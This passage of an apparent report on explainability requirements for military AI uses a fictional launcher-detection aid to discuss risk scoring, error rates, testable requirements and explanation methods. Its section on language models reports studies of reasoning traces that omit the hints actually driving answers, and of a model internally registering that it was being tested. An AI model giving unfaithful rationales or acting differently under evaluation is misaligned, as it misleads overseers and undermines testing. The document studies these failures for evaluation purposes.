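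The worked example is a fictional assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed an opportunity to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. A controller may be unable to understand a recommendation in time because the traffic is at the edge of what the system can handle, or because the sequence keeps changing in response to small changes in the input. The controller may then learn to ignore the assistant, or may follow it without understanding it.

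Both causes in this example are in the recommendations themselves, although an incomprehensible recommendation looks like a problem with the explanation. A better display would not stop the sequence from changing. One remedy for this instability is hysteresis, which uses different levels for switching on and switching off. The launcher aid could raise a flag when the score goes above 0.8 and keep it until the score drops below 0.7, so that small changes in the score would not make the flag flicker. The paper does not report a trial on a real system, so it is unknown whether engineers find more hazards with its method than with older ones.

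The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) adds criticality analysis, a way to check suspected causes of danger. Engineers identify a condition that seems to make situations more dangerous, an expert proposes a causal explanation, and the team collects evidence for or against it. If the explanation holds, the team can group many scenarios under one cause instead of testing each one.

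An expert might suspect that a low sun causes the launcher aid to give false alerts, because the long shadow of a crane's boom resembles a missile tube. The team could photograph the same cranes at noon and in the evening. If the evening pictures produce far more false alerts, the team adds the angle of the sun to the test plan as a condition.

The analyst looks only at what the system flags. If the system mistakes a tanker for a launcher, the analyst can catch the error before the flag reaches the targeting staff and possibly leads to a strike. The design has no human check for launchers the system misses, and the requirements have to allow for this.

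### Ranking the risks

The CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, part of the toolkit, scores each risk by combining its likelihood and consequence. A likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, which falls to 4 if mitigation makes the event very unlikely. One example of an acceptance rule requires that every risk score below 6, that there be no risk of human or environmental harm, and that the total in each category, such as operational or political risks, be below 30. If a system does not meet the rule its team has chosen, the decision whether to field it goes to a higher level.

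The scale is too coarse for the launcher aid. Its lowest band, "very unlikely", runs from zero to about 20 per cent, so a team could cut errors from one flight in six to one in six thousand without changing the score. A team can also get a lower, and therefore better, category total by merging two concerns into one. The guide is voluntary and the CDAO does not intend its questions as go/no-go criteria, so it is best suited to starting a discussion.

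NAVAIR (2021), the US Navy's aviation command, describes a method that ranks software by its autonomy and the severity of the harm it could cause. The ranking determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and verify the software. Ordinary software safety engineering uses this kind of ranking instead of estimating how often the software will fail, which suits learned models because their failure rates are unknown early in a project. But autonomy is hard to judge. The launcher aid would rank low because it only advises, yet an analyst with a few seconds per flag may have little influence on the result.

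For the launcher aid, flagging a tanker as a launcher should rank at or near the top, because it could lead to civilian deaths. Missing a launcher should rank just below that. An unfaithful explanation also ranks high, since it could persuade the analyst to accept the false flag. A flickering flag ranks lower, although it wastes time.

### What the error rates mean in use

Suppose the aid detects 95 per cent of launchers and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of the images without one. These figures sound good. The drone sends 1,000 images, of which 20 show a launcher:

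| | Aid flags the image | Aid does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launcher** | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| **No launcher** | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |

The analyst receives about 39 alerts, and roughly half of them are wrong. The reason is that images without a launcher are so common that even a small percentage of them amounts to as many alerts as the launchers produce. Larwood and colleagues define the two measures that separate these effects. Recall is the proportion of launchers that the aid flags, here 95 per cent. Precision is the proportion of flags that are really launchers:

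precision = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.49

The 0.95 is the detection rate, and the 0.98 is the share of images without a launcher. In the denominator, the first 0.02 is the share of images that show a launcher, and the second is the false-alarm rate.

Overall accuracy is useless as a requirement here. The aid classifies about 98 per cent of the images correctly, but so would a program that never flagged anything, because 980 of the 1,000 images contain no launcher.

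Precision also depends on how common launchers are in the test images. The same aid would have a precision of about 98 per cent if half the images showed launchers, but only about 9 per cent if 2 in 1,000 did. A precision requirement therefore means little unless it states how common launchers will be.

The team can also use the formula to see what to improve. Perfect detection would add one true alert per 1,000 images and raise precision only to about 51 per cent. To make four alerts in five correct, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to just under 0.5 per cent. Raising the score at which the aid flags an image would achieve part of this, but the aid would then miss more launchers. SHIELD includes a question about which type of error a project should minimise. For this aid, the answer depends on how much checking the analyst can do.

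### From the error rates to requirements

Suppose the targeting staff decide that at most 1 in 20 of the sightings they receive may be something other than a launcher. They also want sightings from at least 85 per cent of the images that show a launcher.

With the present aid, an analyst who confirms 95 per cent of the true alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of the false ones would forward about 18 launchers and 2 other vehicles. One forwarded sighting in ten would be wrong, which is twice the limit. If the aid's false alarm rate were 0.5 per cent, the same analyst would forward about 18 launchers and an average of 0.5 other vehicles. About 1 forwarded sighting in 38 would then be wrong, so the aid and analyst together would meet the limit.

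Workload is a second reason to reduce false alarms. If the drone sends 1,000 images every 15 minutes and the analyst needs 30 seconds per flag, 39 flags take almost 20 minutes and the analyst falls further behind with each batch. The lower false-alarm rate produces about 24 flags, which take 12 minutes. If each flag came with an explanation that took another ten seconds to read, the total would rise to 16 minutes and the analyst would fall behind again, so the team has to set the limits on accuracy, explanation and time together.

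Explanations can help the analyst with images that the aid flags, but not with finding a launcher that it missed, because the analyst never sees the images it doesn't flag.

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" is too vague to build or test against. A developer could meet it with a heatmap that no analyst understands, and a tester would have no grounds to object. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) also warns that overspecified requirements can become infeasible or too restrictive. Testers could easily check "The system shall overlay a heatmap on every image within 50 milliseconds," for example, but that requirement fixes the method before anyone knows whether heatmaps help. The paper adds that language models can draft requirements quickly, but without guidance the drafts are often vague or incomplete.

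A testable version describes what people must be able to do with the explanation: "Analysts who see the explanation shall dismiss at least 90 per cent of false alerts and confirm at least 95 per cent of true alerts, taking an average of 30 seconds or less per alert. They shall make fewer wrong decisions than analysts who see only the image and the box." The comparison is needed because good analysts might meet the thresholds without any explanation.

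The Department of Defense gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a poor requirement because it does not specify whether the machine must match the best human or the average one, or people at their peak or on a typical day. The launcher requirement avoids most of this ambiguity because the two groups it compares judge the same images in the same test.

The number of test images matters as much as the pass mark. If the aid finds 19 launchers out of 20, its true detection rate could still be as low as 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Larger samples lead to requirements like these:

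| Requirement | Pass mark | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The aid misses no more than 6 of 120 launcher images, which shows that it detects over 90 per cent | Lead developer |
| False alarms | The aid flags no more than 8 of 3,000 images without a launcher, which shows a rate under 0.5 per cent | Lead developer |
| Useful explanation | Analysts dismiss 90 per cent of false alerts, confirm 95 per cent of true ones, and do better than without the explanation | Human-factors lead |
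| Faithful explanation | For 9 flags in 10, covering the highlighted area lowers the score more than covering an equal area elsewhere | Test lead |
| Workload | After two hours at 1,000 images every 15 minutes, no flag has waited more than five minutes | Officer responsible for the aid's use |

The images have to come from separate scenes, because 120 photographs of one launcher provide little more evidence than a single photograph. An aid that only just meets the underlying targets will usually fail these tests, so developers need to exceed the targets by some margin.

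Policy requirements can go through the same process, but it is harder. The Department of Defense acknowledges having no well-established metrics for its ethical principles. It also wants the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09 turned into a testable hypothesis. For a weapon that used the launcher aid, one such hypothesis might be that operators at peak workload still reject 90 per cent of wrong targets. That would cover only part of human judgment, but a team could test whether it was true.

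The department wrote this advice for the old military requirements process, which the Pentagon replaced on 15 January 2026, according to the DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The advice still applies, because an ambiguous sentence is just as hard to test under the new process. Civilian industry has similar difficulties. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), an early report on a study at the lorry maker Daimler Truck, notes that practitioners have little support for handling explainability in requirements.

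### Owners, contracts and reviews

A requirement without an owner is easy to drop when the schedule slips. For each question, SHIELD assigns which role does the work, which is accountable for it, and which support it, give advice or only need to be informed. Each role in the launcher table should also have a name and a date beside it.

The owner also needs access to the evidence, so the contract has to cover training data and diagnostic data, such as records of how the model reached its decisions. The Department of Defense suggests that programmes could invite bids with different levels of data sharing and compare the price of each level with what it would save in testing.

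*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for finding gaps at this stage. Pomales and Charnetzki wrote the paper at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the Pentagon's developmental-test office. The test lead and the programme manager go through 14 items on "derived requirements", the detailed requirements that programme offices develop from top-level goals. The items include logging, monitoring, cybersecurity and whether end users took part.

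The answers then shape the test plan. If the requirements define limits for the hardware, testers test up to those limits. If they don't, the testers run the hardware until it fails and record what that means for its use. This is a practical way to make sure someone deals with a missing requirement. The item on explainability, however, is as vague as the requirements the checklist should catch, because its only instruction is to prioritise "interpretable and explainable AI models". A team could tick it for a simple model that anyone can follow or for an opaque model with a heatmap. In September 2025 the checklist's developers were still looking for partners to validate the recommendations in pilots.

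The European Defence Agency spreads the checks over ten levels, from basic research (level 0) to monitoring (level 9). Each level specifies the data the team should have and ends with a review to decide how to proceed. If the team changes any part of a deployed system, the system goes back to level 7 (integration) or earlier.

The process identifies interpretability as a need at level 3, but the team does not have to test whether explanations are faithful and work for military users until level 6. By then the team has chosen its model and demonstrated it on real data. For the launcher aid, trying rough versions of the explanation with a few analysts at level 3 or 4 would be better. The agency describes the white paper containing this process as "food for thought". Neither the agency nor the CDAO reports results showing that projects which followed their steps had fewer faults.

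### The Athena AI project

Athena AI, an Australian project, is an example of this work inside a development team. The decision-support system identifies people and objects that are unlawful to attack, including civilians, people who are surrendering or injured, and buildings with protected symbols, then warns the operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team included ethics from the project's start in 2018.

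A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions with limited intelligence, and researchers, defence scientists and industry reviewed them. The scenarios shaped the first user interface and the rules in the software. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors specialists then held workshops with the developers on how code might represent the laws of war. The workshops produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months in light of the model's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons reviewers.

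The team also used the Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet from the Open Data Institute, to ask what would happen if the system mislabelled something or learned from biased data. They recorded the answers in a risk matrix that lists each risk, the action to reduce it, the person responsible and the date. At every milestone the team checks whether each risk is still open. Of the documents Roberson and colleagues describe, this matrix comes closest to fully linking each concern to a person who must deal with it.

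They report that the work shaped the system's requirements and later features, that every model can be traced to its training data, and that the company's reputation for this work brought in business. But they took part in the project, and Bornstein works for the company that makes the system. They do not give error rates or compare operators' decisions with and without the system. "Improved ethical decision making" was a core performance indicator, but researchers were still developing ways to measure it, and an independent evaluation by Australian defence scientists had not yet taken place.

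The most important figure would be how often the system fails to recognise that someone is surrendering, because an operator who is used to its warnings may take the absence of one as permission to attack. Limiting this risk would take a requirement that sets a maximum failure rate, not just a mention in a framework.

### Are decision-support systems built outside systems engineering?

The steps above are mostly ordinary systems engineering, the discipline of specifying, building and testing a complex system over its whole life. In *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, an international lawyer, argue that armed forces are developing and deploying AI decision-support systems without following this discipline. They blame the influence of technology companies that release products quickly and correct errors afterwards, which is a poor approach when an error may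 kill somebody. They want teams to identify legal obligations during planning and include requirements for explainability and auditability from the start of design.

Their main evidence is reporting on the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel, which generated large numbers of targets in Gaza. The reporting supports their concern about harm better than their claim about engineering. They concede that both systems could in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the problem lies less in their design than in how the military used them. They do not describe how engineers specified or tested either system.

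Project Maven better illustrates their argument. It began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. After such a change, even a well-engineered tool would be working outside the use its requirements covered, unless someone went back to the first step.

American policy does not support the charge in its broadest form. The Department of Defense already has a manual and a guidebook for testing AI. Its *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* describes guidance that helps programme managers include safety in the systems engineering of unmanned vehicles. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the military's general safety standard requires engineers to assess hazards from AI as well. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, Johnson (2025), then the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, lists a mapping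 to that standard among the features of the Responsible AI Toolkit.

Engineers have had less guidance on how to carry out these assessments. A 2023 presentation to the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, stated that the safety standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. A year later, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and planned to revise it in stages, according to another NDIA presentation. Army aviation specialists were adapting their own risk assessments, and DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) records their complaint that they lacked detailed guidance. The European Defence Agency describes AI as "being developed in isolation" from the larger systems and users it will serve.

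The pressure for speed has also grown. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth says that "speed wins" and orders metrics on how fast priority projects deploy AI, reported at least monthly. A project manager who reports every month on speed but not on missed hazards has a reason to shorten the hazard analysis.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Assaad and Dorsey's. The United States has the procedures, but based on GAO's evidence, some of its projects have not written the requirements that would make those procedures useful. There is little public evidence about other countries. Anyone judging a system can ask for its list of undesirable outputs, the pass mark for each and the name of the owner.

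## Choosing how the system will explain itself

A requirement that states what analysts must be able to do with an explanation does not specify how the system should produce it. Developers can add some explanation methods to a finished model, but others determine what kind of model they build, so the team has to choose a method before training starts.

### DARPA's programme and its three routes

DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that it was aimed at end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to report and which are false alarms. Eleven teams each built a model and an interface to explain it. Some worked on classifying events in video, images and text, some on autonomous systems such as simulated drones, and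 some on both. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

The programme distinguished three routes:

- **Interpretable models:** developers train one from the start, such as a list of rules.
- **Deep explanation:** developers modify a deep network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, so that it learns features people recognise or produces an explanation with its answer.
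- **Model induction:** developers treat a finished model as a black box, feed it many inputs, and fit a simpler model to its answers.

A team building the launcher aid could define measurable features and learn rules from them, train a network to report a missile tube before it reports a launcher, or leave the network unchanged and study how its score changes when parts of the photograph change. These approaches overlap. For example, some heatmaps need access to the network's internal numbers, while others need only its inputs and outputs.

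### Rules and named concepts

A rule list is an ordered series of if–then statements. Training selects the rules and their order. One for the launcher aid might begin: if the vehicle is longer than 11 metres, has at least four axles and carries a cylinder, the score is 0.85; otherwise, if it has a boom, the score is 0.05. An additive model is almost as easy to read:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement, each w is a weight learned in training, and b is a starting value. Each measurement contributes its value times its weight. Explanations of both kinds of model are necessarily faithful, because the model itself is the explanation.

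The launcher aid works from photographs, so something, usually a network, has to extract measurements such as axle counts from the pixels. In a concept model, a network converts the image into scores for named concepts, and a simple formula converts those scores into the answer. Suppose the formula is 0.7 × tube + 0.3 × axles − 0.5 × boom, and the network scores a vehicle 0.9 for a tube, 0.8 for four or more axles and 0.1 for a boom. The result is 0.82, just above the flagging threshold of 0.8. An analyst who can see that the "tube" is really a boom can set the tube to 0 and the boom to 1, which lowers the result to −0.26, far below the threshold.

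Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, give a more general formula for hybrids of networks and rules:

y = g(f(Σ wx + b), z)

Here f is the network's part, z is a rule or a piece of outside knowledge, and g combines them. For the aid, z might be a rule that a vehicle with two axles can't be a launcher. A person can read z but not f, so a hybrid is explainable only to the extent that its decision depends on z.

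Concept models have the same weakness at an earlier step, when the network scores each concept. People marked the tubes in the training photographs, but the network may have learned to give a high "tube" score to anything on a concrete pad. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since someone has to mark every concept in thousands of images. DARPA's teams tried to avoid some of that work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) describes network dissection, an MIT method for finding units in an existing network that respond to recognisable things. Another team, led by Charles River Analytics, added concepts to the input or removed them and recorded the effect on the output, which is better evidence than a label because it tests whether the output depends on the concept.

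### Heatmaps and Shapley values

The simplest heatmap, or saliency map, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes slightly:

sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map takes little more computing than the classification itself, but it measures only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. If the score is already close to its maximum, slightly dimming a missile tube may barely change it, and the map will show the tube as unimportant even if the system would not have raised a flag without it.

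Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which one of DARPA's teams used, works on the patterns that a late layer of the network detects. It weights each pattern by the average gradient of the score with respect to that pattern, then adds up the weighted patterns and keeps only the positive values. The resulting map is smoother but coarse, and might cover a whole vehicle. Both methods need access to the network's internals.

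Occlusion does not. The developer covers one region at a time and records how far the score drops:

sᵢ = f(image) − f(image with region i covered)

The faithfulness test in the launcher aid's requirements works in nearly the same way as an occlusion map, so an occlusion map would pass almost automatically. Testers should cover the highlighted area differently from how the developers did, for instance with a patch of the surrounding sand instead of a grey square.

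Regions can also depend on each other, and occlusion handles this badly. Suppose the aid gives these scores to one photograph:

| Visible regions | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither tube nor pad | 0.10 |
| Tube only | 0.30 |
| Pad only | 0.60 |
| Tube and pad | 0.90 |

Covering the tube costs 0.30 and covering the pad costs 0.60. Together that makes 0.90, although the two regions raised the score by only 0.80. Shapley values remove the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Each region receives the average of what it adds over every order in which the regions could appear:

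φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in the set, n is the total number of regions, and v is the score when only those regions are visible. With two regions both weights are one half:

- tube: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.25
- pad: ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.55

The values add up to 0.80, as they should, and the pad accounts for more than two thirds of that total. A developer would want to know this before anyone used the aid in a desert with fuel depots.

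Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination of regions. Two regions have 4 combinations, but 50 have more than a million billion, so software estimates the values from a sample. The values also depend on how regions are covered. A truck with a grey rectangle over its middle is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score for it may mean little. Neither a heatmap nor a Shapley value explains why a region matters, and a bright patch over a cylinder fits "missile tube" and "tanker body" equally well.

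### Simple copies, counterfactuals and examples

Model induction in its local form explains one output at a time. The software makes many altered versions of the photograph, runs the model on each, and fits an additive model g to the results, giving more weight π to versions close to the original:

minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The weights in g are the explanation. They apply only to images close to that photograph, and a different set of alterations can produce different weights. A global version, which a team at Texas A&M called mimic learning, trains one simple model to copy the deep model on all its data.

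Teams usually check a copy by measuring how often it agrees with the original, but this is misleading when targets are rare. The launcher aid flags about 39 images in 1,000, so a copy that never flagged anything would agree with it on 96 per cent of images without explaining any of its flags. The team should measure agreement on the flagged images and on the vehicles the aid most often confuses.

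A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the system's answer. Formally, the changed input is the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) from the original input x while f(x′) falls below the threshold. This method suits data in which each number means something to the user. An operator watching air tracks can understand that the system would have classed an aircraft as civilian if it had been flying 60 knots slower. In images, the smallest change is often noise too faint for a person to see, so the search has to allow only realistic changes, such as replacing a pad with sand. Several changes may be equally small, and whoever designs the display decides which one the operator sees.

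Explanation by example shows training cases that resemble the new one. In Gunning's illustration, a system labels a face as angry because it is like one group of faces and unlike another. The team at Rutgers University chose its examples by Bayesian teaching, which favours sets of examples from which a learner would infer the model's decision:

P(examples | decision) ∝ P(learner infers decision | examples) × P(examples)

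Turek describes a version for chest images, built with GE Healthcare, that explains why the algorithm did or did not find a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. People find examples easy to read, but they have to guess what the examples have in common. An analyst who sees three launchers on concrete pads will probably assume that the launchers, not the pads, are the relevant feature.

Some of DARPA's teams used networks to write explanations, such as one that identifies a bird as a downy woodpecker because it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. Gunning and Aha note that a second network could generate such text without identifying the features that the classifier used. The explanation would then describe woodpeckers well but provide no evidence about how the classifier identified the bird.

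### Why a language model's rationale need not be faithful

This problem is sharper with language models, which write fluent justifications. Suppose a staff officer asks an assistant to compare two routes and mentions that the commander prefers the northern one. The assistant recommends the northern route and gives reasons about bridges and cover. Those reasons may all be true, but the assistant would have recommended the southern route if the officer hadn't mentioned the commander's preference.

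Many current models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace is more likely to be faithful than a rationale written afterwards, because the model computes its answer partly from the trace. But Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can still mislead. The model may have already settled on an answer and write the trace to justify it. It may need the extra computation that writing a trace allows, although the words do not reflect that computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry information that a human reader can't see.

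Each failure needs its own test. Testers can detect justifications written to fit an answer by planting a cue in the question, checking whether it changes the answer, and looking for any mention of it in the trace. They can test whether the model depends on its stated reasoning by inserting mistakes into the trace or replacing it with meaningless filler, two of the probes that *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that reasoning. They can look for hidden information by rewording the trace without changing its meaning and checking whether performance falls. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests.

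Most of the published measurements use planted hints. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint that had changed its answer only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the method on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, and a model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models failed to mention hints that appealed to a user's opinion, like the officer's remark, in almost half the cases where those hints changed the answer.

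Young also compared the trace with the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. Most users read only the answer. A military team that logs only the final text would lose much of the evidence an investigator would need. The exact percentages are uncertain, since three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap between trace and answer is much larger than that.

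Newer models do not reliably explain themselves better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model read Astra's trace and answered questions about what Astra had done. At most trace lengths, the second model did worse with Astra's traces than with those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter traces that left out the evidence, and some traces were empty or nearly so. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its trace gave a rationale that appeared independent of the change. Astra's final answers to those questions still cited the change more often than Sol's did, the reverse of Young's pattern.

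Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask a more practical question, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave five predictor models a question, another model's answer and a slightly different question, and had them predict the second answer with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

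gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, their error rate falls from 30 to 21 per cent, a gain of 30 per cent (0.09 ÷ 0.30). Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information that an outsider cannot reconstruct.

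However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about an unavoidable crash, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight into four men, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, it made the car swerve into the men.

These results are compatible with Young's, because a model's explanations can improve predictions on average and still leave out what decided a particular case. The explanations are therefore much more useful to a tester who collects thousands of them than to a staff officer who has one recommendation to accept or reject.

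*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that explanations can also change between runs on the same input. If a commander asks a week later why the assistant recommended the northern route, a new explanation may have little to do with the original output, so the system has to save the trace and the explanation when it makes the recommendation. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so testers should measure accuracy with explanations switched on if the unit will use the system that way.

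### Reading a language model's internal state

Researchers can rely less on the model's own account by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. One established tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks each list into a combination of learned components. People or other models then label each component by looking at the inputs that activate it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get a description in ordinary English instead. They train two copies of the model together. One, the verbalizer, converts an activation h into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

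L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

A text that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The Anthropic team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test although its text never mentioned one. This matters to military testers because test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if it responds differently when tested.

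The descriptions sometimes contain false details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them by other means. In one check, they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edited description back into an activation and fed it to the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also reports incomplete and inaccurate descriptions, and proposes further training to reduce them.

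*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a description of the information in a layer does not show whether the model used it. The rhyme experiment answers this in one case, since the edit changed the output, but a team would have to run such a test for every claim it wanted to rely on. For now, these tools are for specialists auditing a model, and they require access to its activations.

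### Does explainability cost accuracy?

DARPA's programme assumed that making a system more explainable usually makes it less accurate. Gunning and Aha describe an apparently inherent tension in which the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, are the least explainable, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. Their well-known graph of this trade-off is "notional", meaning that it does not show measured data.

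By its end, the programme had evidence against the strongest form of the assumption. Turek reports a technique called Guided Zoom, which takes a network's candidate answers, uses an explanation method to find the evidence for each, and compares it with the evidence seen in training. Accuracy on a set of similar-looking aircraft rose from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, which removed about one error in nine, and it also rose for dog breeds and bird species. Explanation tools can therefore make a deep network more accurate. But the underlying network was as opaque as before, so the result does not show whether an interpretable model could replace it.

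Whether a simple model performs worse than a complex one depends mostly on the data. Cynthia Rudin, the computer scientist behind the husky example, argues that simple models often do about as well on structured data with meaningful features, such as an engine's hours, temperature and vibration, or an aircraft's speed, height and heading. With such data, someone has already decided what to measure. In photographs, sound and free text, a single pixel or sample means nothing alone, and the model has to find the useful patterns itself. Hagos and Rawat describe the opacity of neural networks as a consequence of handling such complex data. The trade-off between simplicity and performance is therefore probably real for the launcher aid, but it may not exist for software that predicts helicopter breakdowns.

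The opaque model may also be less accurate than it seems. Druce, Niehaus and Moody (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, concluded from their work in the programme that many apparently high-performing agents, trained by trial and error, were extremely brittle and hard to explain. If three points of a network's accuracy come from recognising concrete pads, a simpler model that ignores the pads gives up only accuracy that the network would lose outside the desert anyway.

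A team can settle the question for its own system by training both kinds of model on the same data and testing them in conditions the training data did not cover. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, a rule list finds 16 of 20 launchers and the network finds 19. The targeting staff can then decide whether finding three more launchers matters more than having rules they can read. If the system were required to find at least 85 per cent of launchers, they would have to choose the network. If the gap were one launcher in 200, the opaque model would be hard to justify.

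### Computing power, classified data and bought-in models

Methods that work in a laboratory may be too slow in the field. If developers divide each image into 196 regions, an occlusion map needs 196 extra runs of the model. Explaining the 39 flags in a batch of 1,000 images would therefore take 7,644 runs. A ground station computer that takes 20 milliseconds per run would finish in about two and a half minutes. A small processor on the drone that took ten times as long would need about 25 minutes, but the next batch arrives after 15. A gradient map takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary runs, so the drone could produce these maps in time. The team could also send the flagged images to the ground station and explain them there, as long as the radio link holds.

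Security classification limits what an explanation may contain. Explanation by example is affected most because it displays training images, and an analyst cleared to see the drone's pictures may not be cleared to see the satellite photographs in the training set. The team would need a separate library of releasable examples, which might leave out the ones that influenced the model most. Explanation software also has to run on the classified network, where it may be unavailable.

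Buying a model from a supplier removes more options. If the armed forces can only send inputs and receive outputs, they can use occlusion, sampled Shapley values, local copies and counterfactuals, but not gradients, network dissection or readings of activations. Suppliers of language models often withhold the raw reasoning trace too. Davies and Bearman say this is because competitors could train their own models on the traces, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Developers also worry that details of a model's architecture will leak. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of the reasoning happens outside the text.

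Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw traces and relevant architectural details to qualified third parties, including governments. Several developers have shared raw traces with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms, and a defence ministry could ask for the same in its contract. The ministry would not need to negotiate access to a model with downloadable weights, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained autoencoders for several such models. The best downloadable models lag some months behind the strongest closed ones, but for a task that both can do well enough, being able to inspect the model is probably worth the lag.

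### Explanations that help an adversary

A commander wants a system to be predictable to friendly forces but not to the enemy, and explanations can help the enemy predict it. If a heatmap shows that the launcher aid relies on the tube, an enemy who sees it learns what to cover. A counterfactual is worse, because it amounts to instructions for avoiding detection. Someone who can query a system repeatedly can also use its explanations to build a working copy with fewer queries than they would need with the answers alone.

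This is a reason to restrict who sees an explanation rather than to do without one. The official texts mostly call for relevant personnel to understand the system, so a team can meet them without publishing anything. The team should classify explanations at least as highly as the model, keep stored explanations off any drone that might crash behind enemy lines, and decide in advance what allies may see. A court or a parliamentary inquiry may later want more than the armed forces wish to disclose, and a saved record lets an investigator with security clearance examine the decision without making the record public.

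Secrecy also gives little protection to a weak model. An enemy can park tankers on concrete pads and watch which ones draw attention, without seeing a heatmap. If the developers find the weakness first, they can correct it. An explanation reveals less to an enemy when the model relies on the right features, since the enemy already knows that a launcher is easier to recognise with its tube showing.

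### Matching the method to the user

| Method | Best suited to | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list or additive model | Operators, lawyers, testers | Tables of meaningful measurements | Usually less accurate on images, sound and text |
| Concept model | Operators who can correct a concept | Images with labelled parts | The network may detect a concept for the wrong reason |
| Heatmap | Developers; operators with time to check | Images | Shows where the model responded, not why |
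| Shapley values | Developers, testers | Tables; images divided into a few regions | Slow, and sensitive to how software hides a feature |
| Simple copy of the model | Developers, testers | Any, including bought-in models | May disagree with the original on the cases that matter |
| Counterfactual | Operators, reviewers | Tables | Unrealistic changes in images; useful to an enemy |
| Similar examples | Operators | Images, past cases | The user must guess the similarity; examples may be classified |
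| Written rationale or reasoning trace | Testers, investigators | Text | May omit what decided the answer |
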